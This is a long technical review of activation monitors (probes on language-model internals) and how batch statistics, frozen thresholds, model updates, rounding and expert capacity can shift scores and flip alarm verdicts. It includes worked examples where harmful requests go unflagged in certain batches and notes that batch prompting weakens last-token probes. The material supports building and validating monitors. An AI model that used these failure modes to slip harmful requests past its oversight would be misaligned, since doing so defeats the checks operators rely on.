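# Batch dependence, learned thresholds and the reliability of activation monitors

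## How activation monitors work and where a batch or a threshold can enter

An activation monitor reads a neural network's internal computations while the network runs, turns them into a score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers attach these monitors to large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, to catch problems such as requests for dangerous help and deceptive answers. Language models sometimes produce harmful text even after safety training, so operators add a second layer of defence, typically another language model that reads the text. *Activation Monitoring*, a paper at the 2024 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, made an early case for reading the internal computations instead. Simple activation monitors did about as well as strong text classifiers, and the errors of the two were uncorrelated, which is a reason to run both.

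### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it a little. These numbers are the activations, and none of them is labelled. Beam, a current model with 501 billion parameters, has 52 layers and a width of 5,120, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so it produces 5,120 numbers per token at each layer.

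A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict one property, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers first built probes to find out what a network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a wave of such work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover properties such as sentence length from one layer's activations. A monitor runs the same sort of classifier on live traffic. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

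Since a prompt has many tokens, the probe also needs a rule for combining them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared several rules for detecting conversations that could lead to serious harm, using activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Averages over all tokens worked best, with or without learned weights, while reading only the last token worked consistently badly. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with similar accuracy, because the model has already computed the activations. They also made odd mistakes. One probe flagged a harmless message about fetching a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" until the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

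A sparse autoencoder takes a less direct route. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few active units, called latents, out of a large dictionary. An encoder computes a value for every latent, a rule sets most of the values to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original vector from what remains. When Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, worked on the small model Gemma 2 2B, they used a dictionary of 16,384 latents and let an average of 16, 32 or 64 of them stay active. People can often attach a meaning to a latent, so a monitor might watch one latent directly, or a probe might read the latents in place of the raw activations. Such a monitor can have two thresholds, one that decides whether a latent counts as active and one that decides whether to raise the alarm. (McKenzie and colleagues left sparse autoencoders aside,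 citing reports that they are unreliable for monitoring.)

### One request, from arrival to alarm

When a user sends a prompt to a monitored model, the server almost always processes it together with other inputs, because this uses the hardware far more efficiently. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a paper from a company that develops monitoring software, describes what happens next in vLLM, a common serving engine.

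At each step, the engine's scheduler picks a set of requests, which may include prompts that the model is still processing in chunks and answers that it is extending by one token. The engine stacks the tokens from all these requests as rows of one table and sends the table through the layers in a single forward pass. Requests join and leave between steps, so a row that held one user's token may hold another user's at the next step. The monitoring software must therefore work out at every step which row belongs to which request. It then copies the rows that the probe needs, computes the score and compares it with the threshold. If the score is high enough, it flags or aborts the request. An abort in vLLM takes effect at the next step at the earliest, so the model still produces at least one more token.

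Khatri's worked example used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with a probe for toxic comments and a threshold of 0.5. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025, and the model went on to answer. An insult scored 0.991, and the software stopped the answer after one token, a line break. Both scores were too far from 0.5 for a small disturbance to change either verdict. The software also handled one sequence at a time, so no other request shared the batch. On a busy server, scores may fall closer to the threshold and requests may share a batch.

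### Counting right and wrong alarms

For example, a monitor might score nine prompts from 0 to 10. The four harmful prompts score 9, 8, 6 and 4, and the five harmless ones score 7, 3, 3, 1 and 0. With the threshold at 5, the monitor flags three of the four harmful prompts, a true-positive rate of 75%, and one of the five harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm but lowers the true-positive rate to 50%.

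AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, and calculating it requires no threshold. The nine prompts make 20 harmful–harmless pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in all but two of them, where the harmless prompt scores 7 and the harmful ones score 6 and 4. The AUROC is therefore 18/20, or 0.90.

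Adding 3 to every score changes neither the order of the prompts nor the AUROC. But at the old threshold of 5, the monitor flags all four harmful prompts and three of the five harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 60%.

This happens to real monitors. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model while keeping the same probes and thresholds. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from roughly 10,000 to 151,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the comparisons.

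Even when the model hasn't changed, a monitor with a high AUROC can miss many cases at a low false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues' probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, but the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. They recommended using such probes as a first filter, where a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refused customer.

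### What batch dependence means

A monitor gives input x the score s(x, B) when the model processes x in batch B. The score is batch-independent if it is the same for every batch that contains x, including the batch that contains only x, and batch-dependent otherwise. A score that varies with either the number of other inputs or their content is batch-dependent.

The definition is very strict, since even a difference in the last binary digit violates it. An operator cares more about verdict flips, where the alarm decision on the same example changes between two runs. For a fixed threshold T, the verdict flips between two batches only if T lies between the two scores. If no batch can move a score by more than ε from its value in validation, only inputs that scored within ε of the threshold could flip. Among the nine prompts above, with the threshold back at 5, a shift of up to 0.5 changes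 no verdict, but a shift of up to 1.5 could flip the verdicts on the harmful prompts at 6 and 4. The importance of batch dependence therefore depends on how far the batch can move a score and how many inputs score near the threshold. The size of the shift depends heavily on its cause.

Some scores depend on the batch by design. The standard example is batch normalization, a layer that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced for image models in *Batch Normalization*. In training, it rescales each activation using batch statistics, the mean and variance of that activation over the current batch. An activation of 6 therefore comes out high if the others in the batch are ones and twos, and low if they are tens and twelves.

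Batch dependence can also enter after the probe has scored each sample. McKenzie and colleagues tested a two-stage design in which a probe scores all samples and those closest to the median score go on to a more compute-intensive language model. The final score for those samples is the average of the probe's and the language model's scores. The probe's score for a sample x does not depend on the other samples, but the final score does, because x goes to the language model only if its probe score is close enough to the group's median. In their experiments, the group was a set of evaluation samples. A live service that uses this design has to define which requests make up the group, and that choice affects verdicts.

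Frozen statistics avoid this dependence on the batch. Once a network with batch normalization has finished training, Ioffe and Szegedy replace the batch's mean and variance with values estimated once from training data, because they want the output to depend "only on the input". Probes often work the same way. In Khatri's (2026) experiments on three language models, reported in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, each probe rescaled its inputs with fixed statistics from its training set, which made the rescaling batch-independent. But frozen statistics describe the data and the model as they were when the statistics were computed. If the live inputs or the model later drift, scores shift in every batch alike. The alarm threshold is also a frozen number, and a stale one can produce a false-positive rate like the 15% that Shire and Kim measured.

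Rounding changes scores by much less. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In many routines on graphics processors, that order depends on the shape of the batch. When the same author varied batch size and numerical precision, 0.076% of the verdicts on prompts flipped.

The remaining cause is competition for a shared resource. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Beam has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses 8 for each token. If the software limits how many tokens an expert may take, tokens from different users can compete for the same places. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that the model's output is then a fixed function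 of the whole batch and no longer of the single sequence. If an expert has room for four tokens and five arrive, one goes without that expert's contribution. Its activations differ from then on, which changes the input to a probe in a later layer.

How common this is in deployed models depends on the software. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes such limits for running models, because one overloaded expert holds up all the others. An expert over its limit discards the excess tokens, either at random or by lowest score. If it discards by score, the order of the tokens no longer matters, but whether a token with a middling score is kept would still depend on how many other tokens in the batch go to the same expert. Other models have no limit. The mixtures of experts in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) are "dropless", so every token reaches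 the experts that the router chose for it. Knowing that a model is a mixture of experts is therefore not enough to tell whether its activations depend on other people's requests.

Requests can also compete within the monitoring software. Undercurrent can run a probe separately, feeding it activations from a short queue, so that a slow probe does not delay the answer. When the queue is full, the software discards the oldest entries by default. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, it discarded 529 of 1,008 activations. That test had no competing users, but on a shared server the probes for different requests share a pool of worker threads. A probe that follows a whole answer could miss tokens because other users' probes were using the threads.

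### Normalization inside current language models

Batch normalization has the best-documented failures of this kind, but large language models seldom use it, as *SeeDNorm* (2025) notes. It suits text poorly because sequences differ in length. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) explained that, in the recurrent networks of the time, batch normalization would need separate statistics for every position and would have none for the extra positions in a test sequence longer than any in training.

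Layer normalization, a replacement for batch normalization, computes the mean and standard deviation of one layer's activations for one input at one position. A token with the two activations 1 and 7 has mean 4 and standard deviation 3, so layer normalization turns them into −1 and 1, whatever else is in the batch. It adds no new dependency between inputs and does the same computation in training and in use, so there are no batch statistics to freeze.

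Zhang and Sennrich's *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced RMSNorm, a simpler variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. For the same token, the root mean square is 5, which gives 0.2 and 1.4. RMSNorm performed comparably to layer normalization and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most openly available language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including those in the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Beam uses it in all its normalization layers.

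The evidence from image models cannot transfer to language models through the monitored model's own normalization layers. It is still useful because it shows, in a well-studied case, what happens when an input's score depends on the other inputs in its batch, or when frozen values no longer fit the data. It applies more directly if the monitor itself uses batch normalization or any other comparison with a group.

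### Several questions in one prompt

"Batch" has a second meaning in this literature. In batch prompting, a user puts several questions into one prompt to save computation. The questions form a single input, so attention, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens in the same sequence, mixes information between them by design. Separate requests in a serving batch share a forward pass, but the engine restricts each request's attention to its own tokens. In the notation above, batch prompting changes x, while server load changes B.

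Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, found that under batch prompting, models became much less reliable at refusing a harmful question when the same prompt also contained harmless ones. Probes still detected the harmful question at its own position, but the signal at the end of the prompt faded as the number of questions grew. This is a serious weakness for any monitor that reads only the last token, even one that is perfectly batch-independent.

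Evidence so far suggests much smaller effects when separate requests share a serving batch. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) compares refusals to the same requests under matched serving conditions. The test detected no overall effect from changing the other requests in the batch, though it could only detect effects of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Individual answers rarely changed, and the changes were more often towards unsafe answers. The candidate changes disappeared when the server ran batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that give an input bit-for-bit the same result in any batch. This suggests that rounding caused them.

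### What a validation result describes

A validation run measures the share of harmless and harmful inputs with s(x, B) above T, for one collection of inputs, one version of the model and whatever batches the test program formed. In service, T stays fixed, but users supply different inputs, the scheduler forms different batches, and the developer may update the model. The quantity that the probe reads can also change. Khatri found that in vLLM's version of the Llama models, the obvious way to capture a layer's output returns only the latest layer's contribution, not the running total on which researchers usually train probes. The error is as large as the signal, but a probe would still produce scores.

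A threshold can also miss its intended false alarm rate without an update or a new server. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave between 18.7% and 20.0% on held-out test data.

A validation result may not describe the monitor that is actually running, and how an operator could notice the mismatch depends on its cause. An operator can detect a stale threshold by running the stored harmless prompts through the current model and counting the alarms. A score that depends on the batch can pass the same check, because a re-test that runs prompts one at a time, or in its own batches, doesn't recreate the batches those prompts would have been part of in service.

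## What the arithmetic of normalization implies for a monitor

Batch normalization compares an activation with a mean and expresses the difference in standard deviations. For a single activation x, Ioffe and Szegedy compute

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ is the mean, σ² is the variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β in training, so it can undo the normalization where that helps. The formula is the same in training and in use, but only the source of μ and σ² changes.

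### Training mode and evaluation mode

In training mode, μ is the average of the batch's n activations and σ² is their average squared distance from μ. In evaluation mode both are fixed, so normalization reduces to one multiplication and one addition, with the same constants for every input.

The frozen values usually come from a moving average. After every training batch, *BatchNorm1d*, a batch normalization layer in the deep-learning library PyTorch, updates its stored mean to 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the batch's mean. If the stored mean is 2 and the next batch has mean 4, the new stored mean is 2.2. A batch's influence takes about seven more updates to halve, so the stored values can lag behind a network that is still changing. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, observed this lag while training an image classifier. They recommend running the finished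 network over 1,000 to 10,000 examples and weighting them all equally, which is closer to what Ioffe and Szegedy originally described.

A deployed batch normalization layer can also use batch statistics because of a setting. If a developer turns off the tracking of running statistics in PyTorch, the layer uses batch statistics in evaluation mode too. If a developer forgets to switch the layer out of training mode, it uses batch statistics and keeps updating its running statistics from live traffic.

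*Batch Renormalization* (Ioffe, 2017) reports that using the stored averages from the start makes training diverge. Suppose the network adds a learned constant b to an activation just before the normalization layer. Raising b by 1 raises the batch mean by 1, so subtracting the mean cancels the change. A training procedure that ignores this cancellation can keep raising b forever without improving anything. The same cancellation affects a monitor, because adding an equal amount to the activation for every input in the batch has no effect on the score.

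### One request in several batches

Suppose a monitor watches one normalized unit and raises an alarm when its score is above 1. Before normalization, the unit's value is usually 1 or 2 for harmless requests and 3 or more for harmful ones. For simplicity, γ is 1, β is 0 and ε is negligible.

Suppose a request with a reading of 3 is batched with three others whose readings are 1, 2 and 2. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the request scores (3 − 2)/0.71 = 1.41 and the monitor raises an alarm. If the other readings are instead 3, 5 and 5, the mean is 4, the standard deviation is 1 and the same request scores −1. The monitor raises no alarm, although the request hasn't changed and the others are more worrying. If all four readings are 5, each equals the mean and scores 0, so every request appears ordinary even though the whole batch is unsafe.

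Now suppose the monitor uses frozen statistics from training data, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The request with an activation of 3 scores 1.41 whatever else is in the batch, and a request with an activation of 5 scores 4.24. But if a model update raises the unit's activation by 1 for every input, a harmless request's activation can rise from 2 to 3, which gives it a score of 1.41 and raises a false alarm. Batch statistics would have cancelled the increase, because the batch mean would also have risen by 1.

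| Request | Neighbours | Score with batch statistics | Score with frozen statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, reads 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.41, alarm | 1.41, alarm |
| Harmful, reads 3 | 3, 5, 5 | −1, missed | 1.41, alarm |
| Harmful, reads 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0, missed | 4.24, alarm |
| Harmless, reads 3 after a general rise of 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 0, no alarm | 1.41, false alarm |

Batch statistics also limit how many requests the monitor can flag. As Ioffe and Szegedy note, the normalized values in a batch must average 0 and their squares must average 1. If two of four requests scored above 1, the other two would have to add up to less than −2, and the four squares would then add up to more than 4, which is impossible. So this monitor can flag at most one request in a batch of four, however many are harmful. In general, the share of a batch that scores above a positive threshold T is less than 1/(1 +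 T²), which is a half for T = 1 and a fifth for T = 2.

In a batch of one, the score is always 0. In *Revisit Batch Normalization*, Lian and Liu (2018) trained a small network on three examples, one at a time, and it failed to learn a reasonable classifier even for those three.

Uniformly harmless batches cause the opposite problem, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies tiny differences. If three requests read 2 and a fourth reads 2.01, the fourth scores about 1.4 with PyTorch's default ε and raises an alarm. Rounding alone could produce a gap of this size, because bfloat16, a number format common in language models, has no values between 2 and about 2.016.

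### Rankings within and across batches

The two kinds of score have a simple relationship, which Ioffe writes out. For any one batch,

frozen score = r × batch score + c

where r is the batch's standard deviation divided by the frozen one, and c is the difference between the two means divided by the frozen standard deviation. For the batch 3, 3, 5, 5, r is 1.41 and c is 2.83, which turns the score of −1 back into 1.41. Ioffe's proposal was to apply this correction during training, so that later layers learn from the same activations that they will receive in evaluation mode.

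Since r is positive, both modes put the inputs of a single batch in the same order. But r and c differ between batches, so inputs from different batches can change order. With batch statistics, the 3 in the first batch scores 1.41 and the 5s in the second score 1. An AUROC that pools many batches can therefore fall even if the inputs within each batch are in the right order.

The batch affects a probe more when the probe reads many units, because each unit has its own r and c. Dividing each unit by its current standard deviation has the same effect as changing the probe's weights from batch to batch, so even two inputs in the same batch can change order in the probe's scores when the rest of the batch changes.

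### Shifts that matter and shifts that don't

Normalizing with batch statistics removes a shift that the whole batch shares, while normalizing with frozen statistics leaves it in the score. Which is better depends on what caused the shift. Four readings of 5 could come from four harmful requests, or from four requests that would have read 2 before an update raised the unit's readings by 3. No rule that uses only these readings can distinguish the two cases.

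Research on image models has mostly dealt with shifts that a classifier should ignore, such as blur or bad weather. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) points out that under these shifts, normalizing with frozen statistics no longer gives the activations the mean and variance that later layers were trained on.

*Be Like Water* (Kaku, Mohan and colleagues, 2020) checked this directly. On ordinary test images, frozen statistics gave features with means near 0 and standard deviations near 1, as intended. On corrupted images, and on movement data from new surgeons and stroke patients, many features were far from these values. The researchers then split the data for each person or type of corruption in half and normalized one half with statistics from the other, which brought the means back to about 0 and the standard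 deviations to about 1.

This kind of correction helps only if the inputs in a batch share the shift. When Schneider and colleagues mixed the corruptions within each batch, batch statistics lost nearly all their advantage.

The inputs in a batch can also share too much. On a highway, a self-driving car's camera records mostly cars, so an average over its recent images reflects the cars as well as the weather. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, call the result "over-whitening" because the normalization removes content that the classifier needs. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) explains that the training statistics normalize badly after a shift, and that the current batch's statistics normalize badly when the test samples are highly correlated.

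The second failure is probably more serious for a safety monitor. Harmful requests may well arrive together, for example when one person sends many versions of the same request, and this is when an operator most needs the alarm.

Some current safety classifiers use such a rule. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) tested a method that needs no labels and sets the decision threshold to the mean score of the batch. Across fourteen models and five benchmarks, it raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe examples, by about two percentage points. The method relies on batches that contain both kinds of example. Unless all the scores are equal, some are above the mean and some below, so the rule would flag part of an entirely harmless batch and pass part of an entirely harmful one.

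### Compromises between the two

Schneider and colleagues blend the two kinds of statistics. For a batch of n inputs, they use

μ = N/(N + n) × frozen mean + n/(N + n) × batch mean

and the same weights for the variance. N is a number that the developer chooses, and it acts as if the training data contributed N extra inputs to the batch. A very large N gives frozen statistics, and N = 0 gives batch statistics. For batches of fewer than 32 images, they suggest an N between 8 and 128.

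In the worked example, with batches of four and the compromise of N = 16, the monitor makes both errors. It misses the harmful request with a reading of 3, batched with readings of 3, 5 and 5, because that request scores 0.77. After the general rise of 1, it still raises a false alarm on the harmless request with a reading of 3, which scores 1.13. With N = 4, the monitor avoids the false alarm but still misses the harmful request, while with N = 64 it catches the harmful request but still raises the false alarm.

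The best N depends on the size of the shift. If the true mean has moved by δ and the inputs are independent, the blended mean has an expected squared error of

(N/(N + n))² × δ² + nσ²/(N + n)²

The first term comes from the stale training mean and the second from the small sample. The sum is smallest when N = σ²/δ², so the best N is 1 for a shift of one standard deviation and 100 for a shift of a tenth of one. But this calculation assumes that the current mean is the right one to subtract, which is wrong if the mean has moved because more of the requests are harmful.

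Another option is to re-estimate the statistics once after a change and freeze them again. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, stored the statistics of the first batch of each type of corrupted image and reused them for all later batches of that type. This kept most of the benefit and removed the dependence on the current batch. Later scores then depend on which requests were in the sample used to re-estimate the statistics. If half of those requests have a reading of 2 and half have a reading of 5, the new mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. Every later request with a reading of 5 scores 1, and the monitor misses it.

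Gong and colleagues use a layer whose correction depends only on the input itself, not on the rest of the batch. The layer starts from the frozen mean and corrects it only if the average over the input's own positions (locations in an image or steps in a time series) differs from it by more than chance would explain. Correcting too readily can also remove useful information.

### How much a large batch helps

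If one reading in a batch of n changes by Δ, the batch mean changes by Δ/n. When a neighbour's reading goes from 2 to 5, the mean rises by 0.75 in a batch of 4 and by 0.03 in a batch of 100. This suggests that scores in a large batch depend very little on any one neighbour.

That is right for the mean, but the standard deviation is more sensitive because it depends on squared distances. Suppose a batch of 100 has the same proportions as before, with 25 requests that read 1, 50 that read 2 and 25 that read 3. Each request that reads 3 scores 1.41. If one of the 2s becomes a 12, the mean rises only to 2.1, but the standard deviation rises from 0.71 to 1.22. The 25 requests that read 3 now score 0.74, so the monitor no longer flags them because of one unusual request in the batch.

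Large batches also help much less when the inputs resemble each other. For independent inputs with variance σ², the batch mean has variance σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. If every pair of inputs has correlation ρ, the variance of the batch mean is instead

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of only 0.1, a batch of 100 gives a mean about as stable as one from nine independent inputs, and no batch, however large, does better than ten. If a customer's program sends hundreds of similar requests at once, adding more of them to the batch barely steadies the mean. They all pull it in the same direction.

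### Ordinary probes are already frozen

The frozen case also applies to monitors without a batch normalization layer. Many probes, including Khatri's, standardize their inputs with training-set means and standard deviations, which is the same operation as batch normalization in evaluation mode. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses this operation for linear probes and notes that most earlier work trained probes on raw activations.

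Using raw activations doesn't avoid the problem, though. In the worked example, the frozen score (x − 2)/0.71 equals 1.41x − 2.83. A linear probe on the raw unit could learn this formula, with the training mean built into its constant, and would then make the same false alarm after a general rise.

Re-estimating the statistics also works for probes. After a model update, Shire and Kim kept their probes' weights fixed and recomputed only the means and standard deviations of the inputs. They describe this as the same principle as re-estimating batch normalization statistics on new data, applied outside the network. Their model of how scores move must include a change in spread as well as a shift.

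Some model updates do more than shift every score by the same amount. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two language models, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the tests, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits, it fell that much in only 1% to 3%. An equal shift in every score leaves AUROC unchanged, so fine-tuning must have changed more than the means. Probes that Duan retrained on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the activations still contained the information, but in a different direction. Realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 stale cases that needed it.

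### How large a disturbance must be to flip a verdict

In symbols, a linear probe's weighted sum is s = w·x + b, where x holds the activations, w the weights and b a constant. If something changes the activations from x to x + d, the new score is s + w·d. For a threshold T, the verdict can flip only if

|w·d| ≥ |s − T|

The right-hand side is the input's margin, its distance from the threshold. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the change must also move the score toward the threshold. It holds whether the disturbance comes from rounding, a model update or other inputs in the batch. If the probe turns its score into a probability, the margin must be measured before that step. For the toxicity probe with a threshold of 0.5, the recipe remark's probability of 0.025 corresponds to a margin of about 3.7.

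The direction of d matters as much as its length. For example, suppose a probe has weights 3 and 4 and an input scores 2 above the threshold. The disturbance (−0.4, 0.3) changes the score by −1.2 + 1.2 = 0. The disturbance (−0.3, −0.4) has the same length but changes the score by −2.5, which flips the verdict. In the worst case, d lies along w and |w·d| is the product of their lengths. If an input's margin is larger than that product, no disturbance of that length can flip its verdict.

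Most disturbances are far from the worst case. If d points in a random direction among k dimensions, w·d is typically about 1/√k of the maximum, or 1/72 for a model with Beam's width of 5,120. This estimate is only a rough guide to rounding errors. Khatri found no systematic drift in them, but they tended to be larger along the directions in which the activations vary most, which a probe may well use.

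Margins also explain why a probe can be more stable than the model it monitors. When Khatri varied the batch size in bfloat16, the model's next token changed 15 times as often as the probe's classification of the same prompts. The model selects from about 100,000 tokens, and the top candidates are often nearly tied, whereas most inputs score far from a probe's threshold.

By the same condition, random disturbances affect the false-positive rate differently from shared ones. Rounding gives each input its own d, so some scores rise and others fall, and the false-positive rate may hardly change. If an update adds the same d to every input, all the verdicts that flip do so in the same direction, and the false-positive rate rises or falls accordingly. Disturbances can also be abrupt. If software selects a sparse autoencoder's active latents across a whole batch, a latent from another input can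 displace one of this input's, and d can then include the displaced latent's entire value.

A probe with several layers has no single w, and the effect of a disturbance depends on the input. The same is true of a unit deep in a network with batch normalization, because each layer passes its altered activations to the next, which may shrink or amplify the change.

The algebra doesn't give the size of w·d in a real system, or the number of inputs with small margins. In the worked example, changing three neighbours moved a score by 2.41, but that batch is tiny and its readings are far apart. On a real server, the movement depends on the traffic, the scheduler, the network and the monitor, and only measurements can show whether it is large enough to matter.

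## Controlled experiments on image models with batch normalization

Image classifiers are convenient for measuring batch dependence because a researcher can choose exactly which images share a batch. The usual experiment keeps the test images the same, changes either their grouping or the source of the means and variances, and compares error rates. These experiments often use CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, or ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photographs. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain versions of the test images with artificial damage such as noise, blur or fog.

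### Learning from the other images in the batch

In *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure*, Hajaj and Gillies (2018) examined whether a network could learn something from how its training batches were put together. They trained classifiers on balanced batches, which contain exactly one image of each class, so a CIFAR-10 batch had ten images. They then tested each network twice, first on single images using frozen statistics, then on balanced batches using the statistics of each batch. The table gives the error rates, with ordinary training on random batches for comparison.

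| Data and network | Random training batches, single test images | Balanced training batches, single test images | Balanced training batches, balanced test batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 4.45% | 4.47% | 0.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 44 layers | 3.89% | 3.9% | 0.69% |
| 10 ImageNet classes | 5.97% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| 50 ImageNet classes | 7.3% | 7.34% | 3.32% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 10.1% | 10.14% | 6.74% |

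To find out how the network did this, Hajaj and Gillies built a batch of ten CIFAR-10 images, one from each class, that it identified with high confidence. They then replaced each of the ten in turn with an image that the network got wrong on its own, and each time the network assigned that image to the missing class. An image that the network recognized with confidence kept its correct class in all ten positions. When the batch contained two uncertain images, the network gave them the two missing classes, or gave both the same one of those two. It had learned to work by elimination, using the images it was confident about to narrow down the classes for the others. Elimination is less useful when more classes are left over, which fits the smaller gains with 50 and 100 classes.

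Nobody could use this to build a better classifier, because balancing the test batches requires the labels that the classifier is supposed to predict. Hajaj and Gillies don't claim otherwise. Their comparison also leaves out a network trained on random batches and tested on balanced ones, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the special training. But the experiment with the travelling image is hard to explain except by information passing between images.

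The middle column of the table shows that, on single images with frozen statistics, the networks trained on balanced batches were indistinguishable from ordinary ones. This is worrying for someone validating a monitor, because a standard test would not have revealed that these networks had learned to use the other images in the batch. The dependence would appear only if someone later ran them with batch statistics.

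Other patterns in the training batches visibly harm performance. Wu and Johnson repeated an experiment of Ioffe's in which every training batch held 32 ImageNet pictures, two from each of 16 classes, so each picture had a partner with the same label. The network predicted well on test batches built the same way, but badly on random batches or with frozen statistics. It is unclear why this pattern hurt ordinary performance when one image per class did not. One possible reason is that elimination helps only with the uncertain images, so the network still has to learn to recognize the rest, whereas a partner helps with every image. Normalizing over 16 images from different classes removed the pattern and solved the problem.

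Such a pattern can arise without anyone arranging it. Some object detectors first propose hundreds of regions in a photograph and then classify each one in a second stage. If that stage uses batch normalization, regions from the same photograph share a batch, and each carries a good deal of information about the others. Wu and Johnson trained a detector of this kind, Mask R-CNN, with one photograph on each processor. Its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30.7 with frozen statistics and 41.5 with statistics from the regions of the test photograph. When they shuffled regions between processors during training, so that each batch mixed several photographs, the score with frozen statistics rose to 41.7. The first detector had scored poorly with frozen statistics because its second stage had learned to rely on batches from a single photograph.

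Using batch statistics at test time is acceptable here because all the regions belong to one input. A monitor could similarly normalize over the tokens of a single prompt without making one user's score depend on another user's prompt.

### Leaks from later video frames

Normalizing within a single input causes a different problem when the input arrives over time. Rivoir, Funke and Speidel (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Batch Normalization for End-to-End Video Learning*, studied networks that analyze video of gallbladder operations. One task was to predict the time until the surgeon used a particular instrument, up to five minutes ahead. During training, a batch held a clip of several minutes, so the statistics used to normalize an early frame were computed partly from later frames, which a live system would not yet have received.

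Suppose some units respond to the instrument, which appears near the end of the clip. The instrument raises their mean over the clip, so normalization subtracts more from them in every frame, including the early ones. The network can learn that a drop in these units means the instrument is coming. It then only has to recognize the instrument, which is much easier than anticipating it.

Rivoir and colleagues first demonstrated the leak with a task that is impossible without it. A small network received batches of two inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to predict for each input whether the other was the same. Batch normalization makes this easy, since two equal values both normalize to 0 and two different ones normalize to −1 and 1. The network solved the task in training, but with frozen statistics it output "different" every time.

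They then ran the trained surgical networks on test videos with batch statistics switched on. The predictions improved as soon as the batch included a later appearance of the instrument, which is direct evidence of the leak. With frozen statistics, the network trained on single clips of 64 frames (about a minute) had an average error of 83.8 seconds. The same design with group normalization, which computes statistics separately for each frame, had an error of 64.4 seconds. The leak probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because single-clip batches also produce poor frozen statistics. When each batch held four clips of 16 frames, the error with batch normalization was only 62.1 seconds, perhaps because a 16-second clip is too short to leak much useful information about the future.

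A monitor that scores an answer while the model is writing it could have the same problem. If its developers validated it on finished answers and normalized over all the tokens of each answer, the early scores would contain information about the later text that the live monitor wouldn't have.

### Frozen statistics that do not fit the network

The stored means and variances can be wrong in two ways. They can be inaccurate estimates, or they can be accurate but differ from the values the network learned to work with.

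Wu and Johnson measured the first kind on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, which they trained on ImageNet in very large batches. After 30 of the 100 passes through the data, the error was 52.8% with the lagging moving averages and 39.4% with statistics they recomputed for the network at that point. By the end of training, the two figures were 24.0% and 23.7%. So the lag matters during training but hardly at all afterwards, provided the training used reasonably large normalization batches.

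With small batches, moving averages still give a higher error than recomputed statistics at the end of training. Wu and Johnson trained another ResNet-50 that normalized over only two images at a time. Its final error was 35.5% with moving averages and 32.0% with statistics recomputed from 10,000 images. They also had to recompute in large enough groups. Groups of 100 were enough, but when they passed the same 10,000 images through the network two at a time, the error was 34.4%, because poor statistics in one layer change the inputs to the next, and the errors build up.

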